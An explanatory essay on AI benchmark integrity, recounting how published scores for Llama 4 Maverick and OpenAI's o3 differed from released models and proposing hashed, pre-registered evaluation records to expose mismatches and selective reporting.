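| Design | What it fixes in advance | Who can check it | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashmarks | Each answer, tied to its question | Anyone who already knows the answer | Nothing beyond the speed of the hash |
| P4Bench | The public problems | Anyone with the proof | Leading models on two kinds of problem |
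| CapBencher | One random correct answer per question | Anyone | Detection of leaked answers |
| TRUCE | The test set, if the keeper commits to it | An auditor, on a random sample | Time and data traffic for four models |
| Blind commit–reveal | The judge's score | Anyone who can read the blockchain | Bias of seven judges on 58 questions |

### Scores that belonged to another version

In April 2025, Meta released its language model Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second on Chatbot Arena. But The Decoder (2025) reports that the version on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version". It wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena, which runs the site, tested it. The Decoder cautions that models with very different ranks often have similar scores.

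LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that it was updating its policies and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality elsewhere on early technical problems. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

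A hash of the tested weights, published with the score, would have exposed the difference on the first day. Meta let anyone download the standard version, so any reader could have hashed it and compared the two hashes. The hash wouldn't have stopped Meta from submitting a special version. LMArena could have prevented the confusion by listing a score under a released model's name only if the hashes matched.

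The same problem arose with OpenAI's o3, even though everyone was open about it. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3 on its puzzles and reported scores of 76% and, with more computing power, 88%. The version that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, had less computing power available and was tuned for use as a product. The preview's training had also included 75% of the first ARC dataset.

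A record tied to the weights and settings would have made it harder to quote the 88% as a score for the released model. The settings also need precise definitions. The preview's 76% and the released model's 41% are both labelled "low", but the label refers to computing power for the preview and to a reasoning setting that users can choose for the released model.

### Scores that moved when the test changed

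OpenAI also claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that both the model and the benchmark had changed since December, so the two scores alone can't show how much each change contributed to the drop. Hashes would have shown that both had changed, but separating the two effects would have required running the old model on the new questions or the new model on the old ones.

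After correcting FrontierMath in 2026, Epoch AI tested a selection of existing models on the second version and found that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Including the dataset hash in each result wouldn't have prevented the errors, but it would prevent readers from accidentally comparing an old score with a new one.

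The scoring code can affect a score as much as the questions do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, changed its software in April 2025 to accept multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 points on the company's index, while Maverick gained one point. The new rule seems fairer because it credits models for picking the right option. A hash of the scoring code would have shown that the rule had changed, but not which rule was better.

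A score also depends on how missing answers are counted. At its highest setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of ARC Prize's 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 finished were probably easier than the rest. At the medium setting, o3 returned 93 answers, and ARC Prize counted the seven missing ones as wrong. A certificate therefore needs to include both the pass mark and the rule for missing answers.

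### What the label on a score identifies

Published scores usually come with some identifying details. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a private test of formal mathematical proofs, gives a version number (1.1), a date, and the cost, tokens and time per test for each model. ARC Prize names the model, the reasoning setting and the puzzle set. It also publishes the answers to its public puzzles and the software that runs the tests, so outsiders can repeat the tests on those puzzles.

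These labels are helpful, but people choose them. If a keeper corrects one question and forgets to change the version number, "v1.1" will refer to two different tests. A hash of the test files would change automatically. Model names have the same problem as version numbers, since a company can update a model without renaming it.

Even a signed certificate may not cover the score. TRUCE creates one for every submission, but uses it to identify the two parties to each other and encrypt their connection. To certify the score, the platform would have to sign the whole claim, as the insurer's auditor does, and include the prompts and settings.

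Such a record would have exposed most of the mismatches described above, but it would not have revealed whether a provider had run many accurately labelled tests and published only the best.

### Registering every attempt

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private versions of Meta's models on Chatbot Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

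*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much luck could contribute by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference is within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this error. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical entries would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

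LMArena also disputes the simulated gain of 100 points from testing ten versions, because the researchers chose how much the versions varied. Elsewhere, the paper gives a smaller gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also argues that early testing benefits users by helping companies find their best model.

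LMArena is right that new votes gradually remove the luck from a score, for the same reason that fresh cases protect an audit. But most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, so a lucky score on them isn't corrected in this way. LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls on LMArena to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

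A stricter approach is to register every run before anyone knows the result. The keeper gives the run a number and signs a dated record with commitments to the model, test set, scoring code and settings, then adds the score afterwards. If run 7 has no score, readers can see that its result is missing. For companies that may not want to reveal unreleased products, a commitment can hide a model's identity until its release while the number of attempts stays public. A reader who sees one pass in ten attempts can then allow for luck.

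Like any log of runs, a registry doesn't include tests a company runs privately. If the benchmark is public, a company can try a thousand versions on its own computers and register only the best one. Registration therefore works only if the keeper withholds the questions until the company has registered.

The registry also needs a rule for runs that stop early. ARC Prize had good reason to leave out o3's incomplete result, but if a registry ignored every unfinished run, a company could hide a bad result by stopping the test. Counting each missing answer as wrong would remove that incentive, but it would also lower the scores of some runs that crashed by accident.
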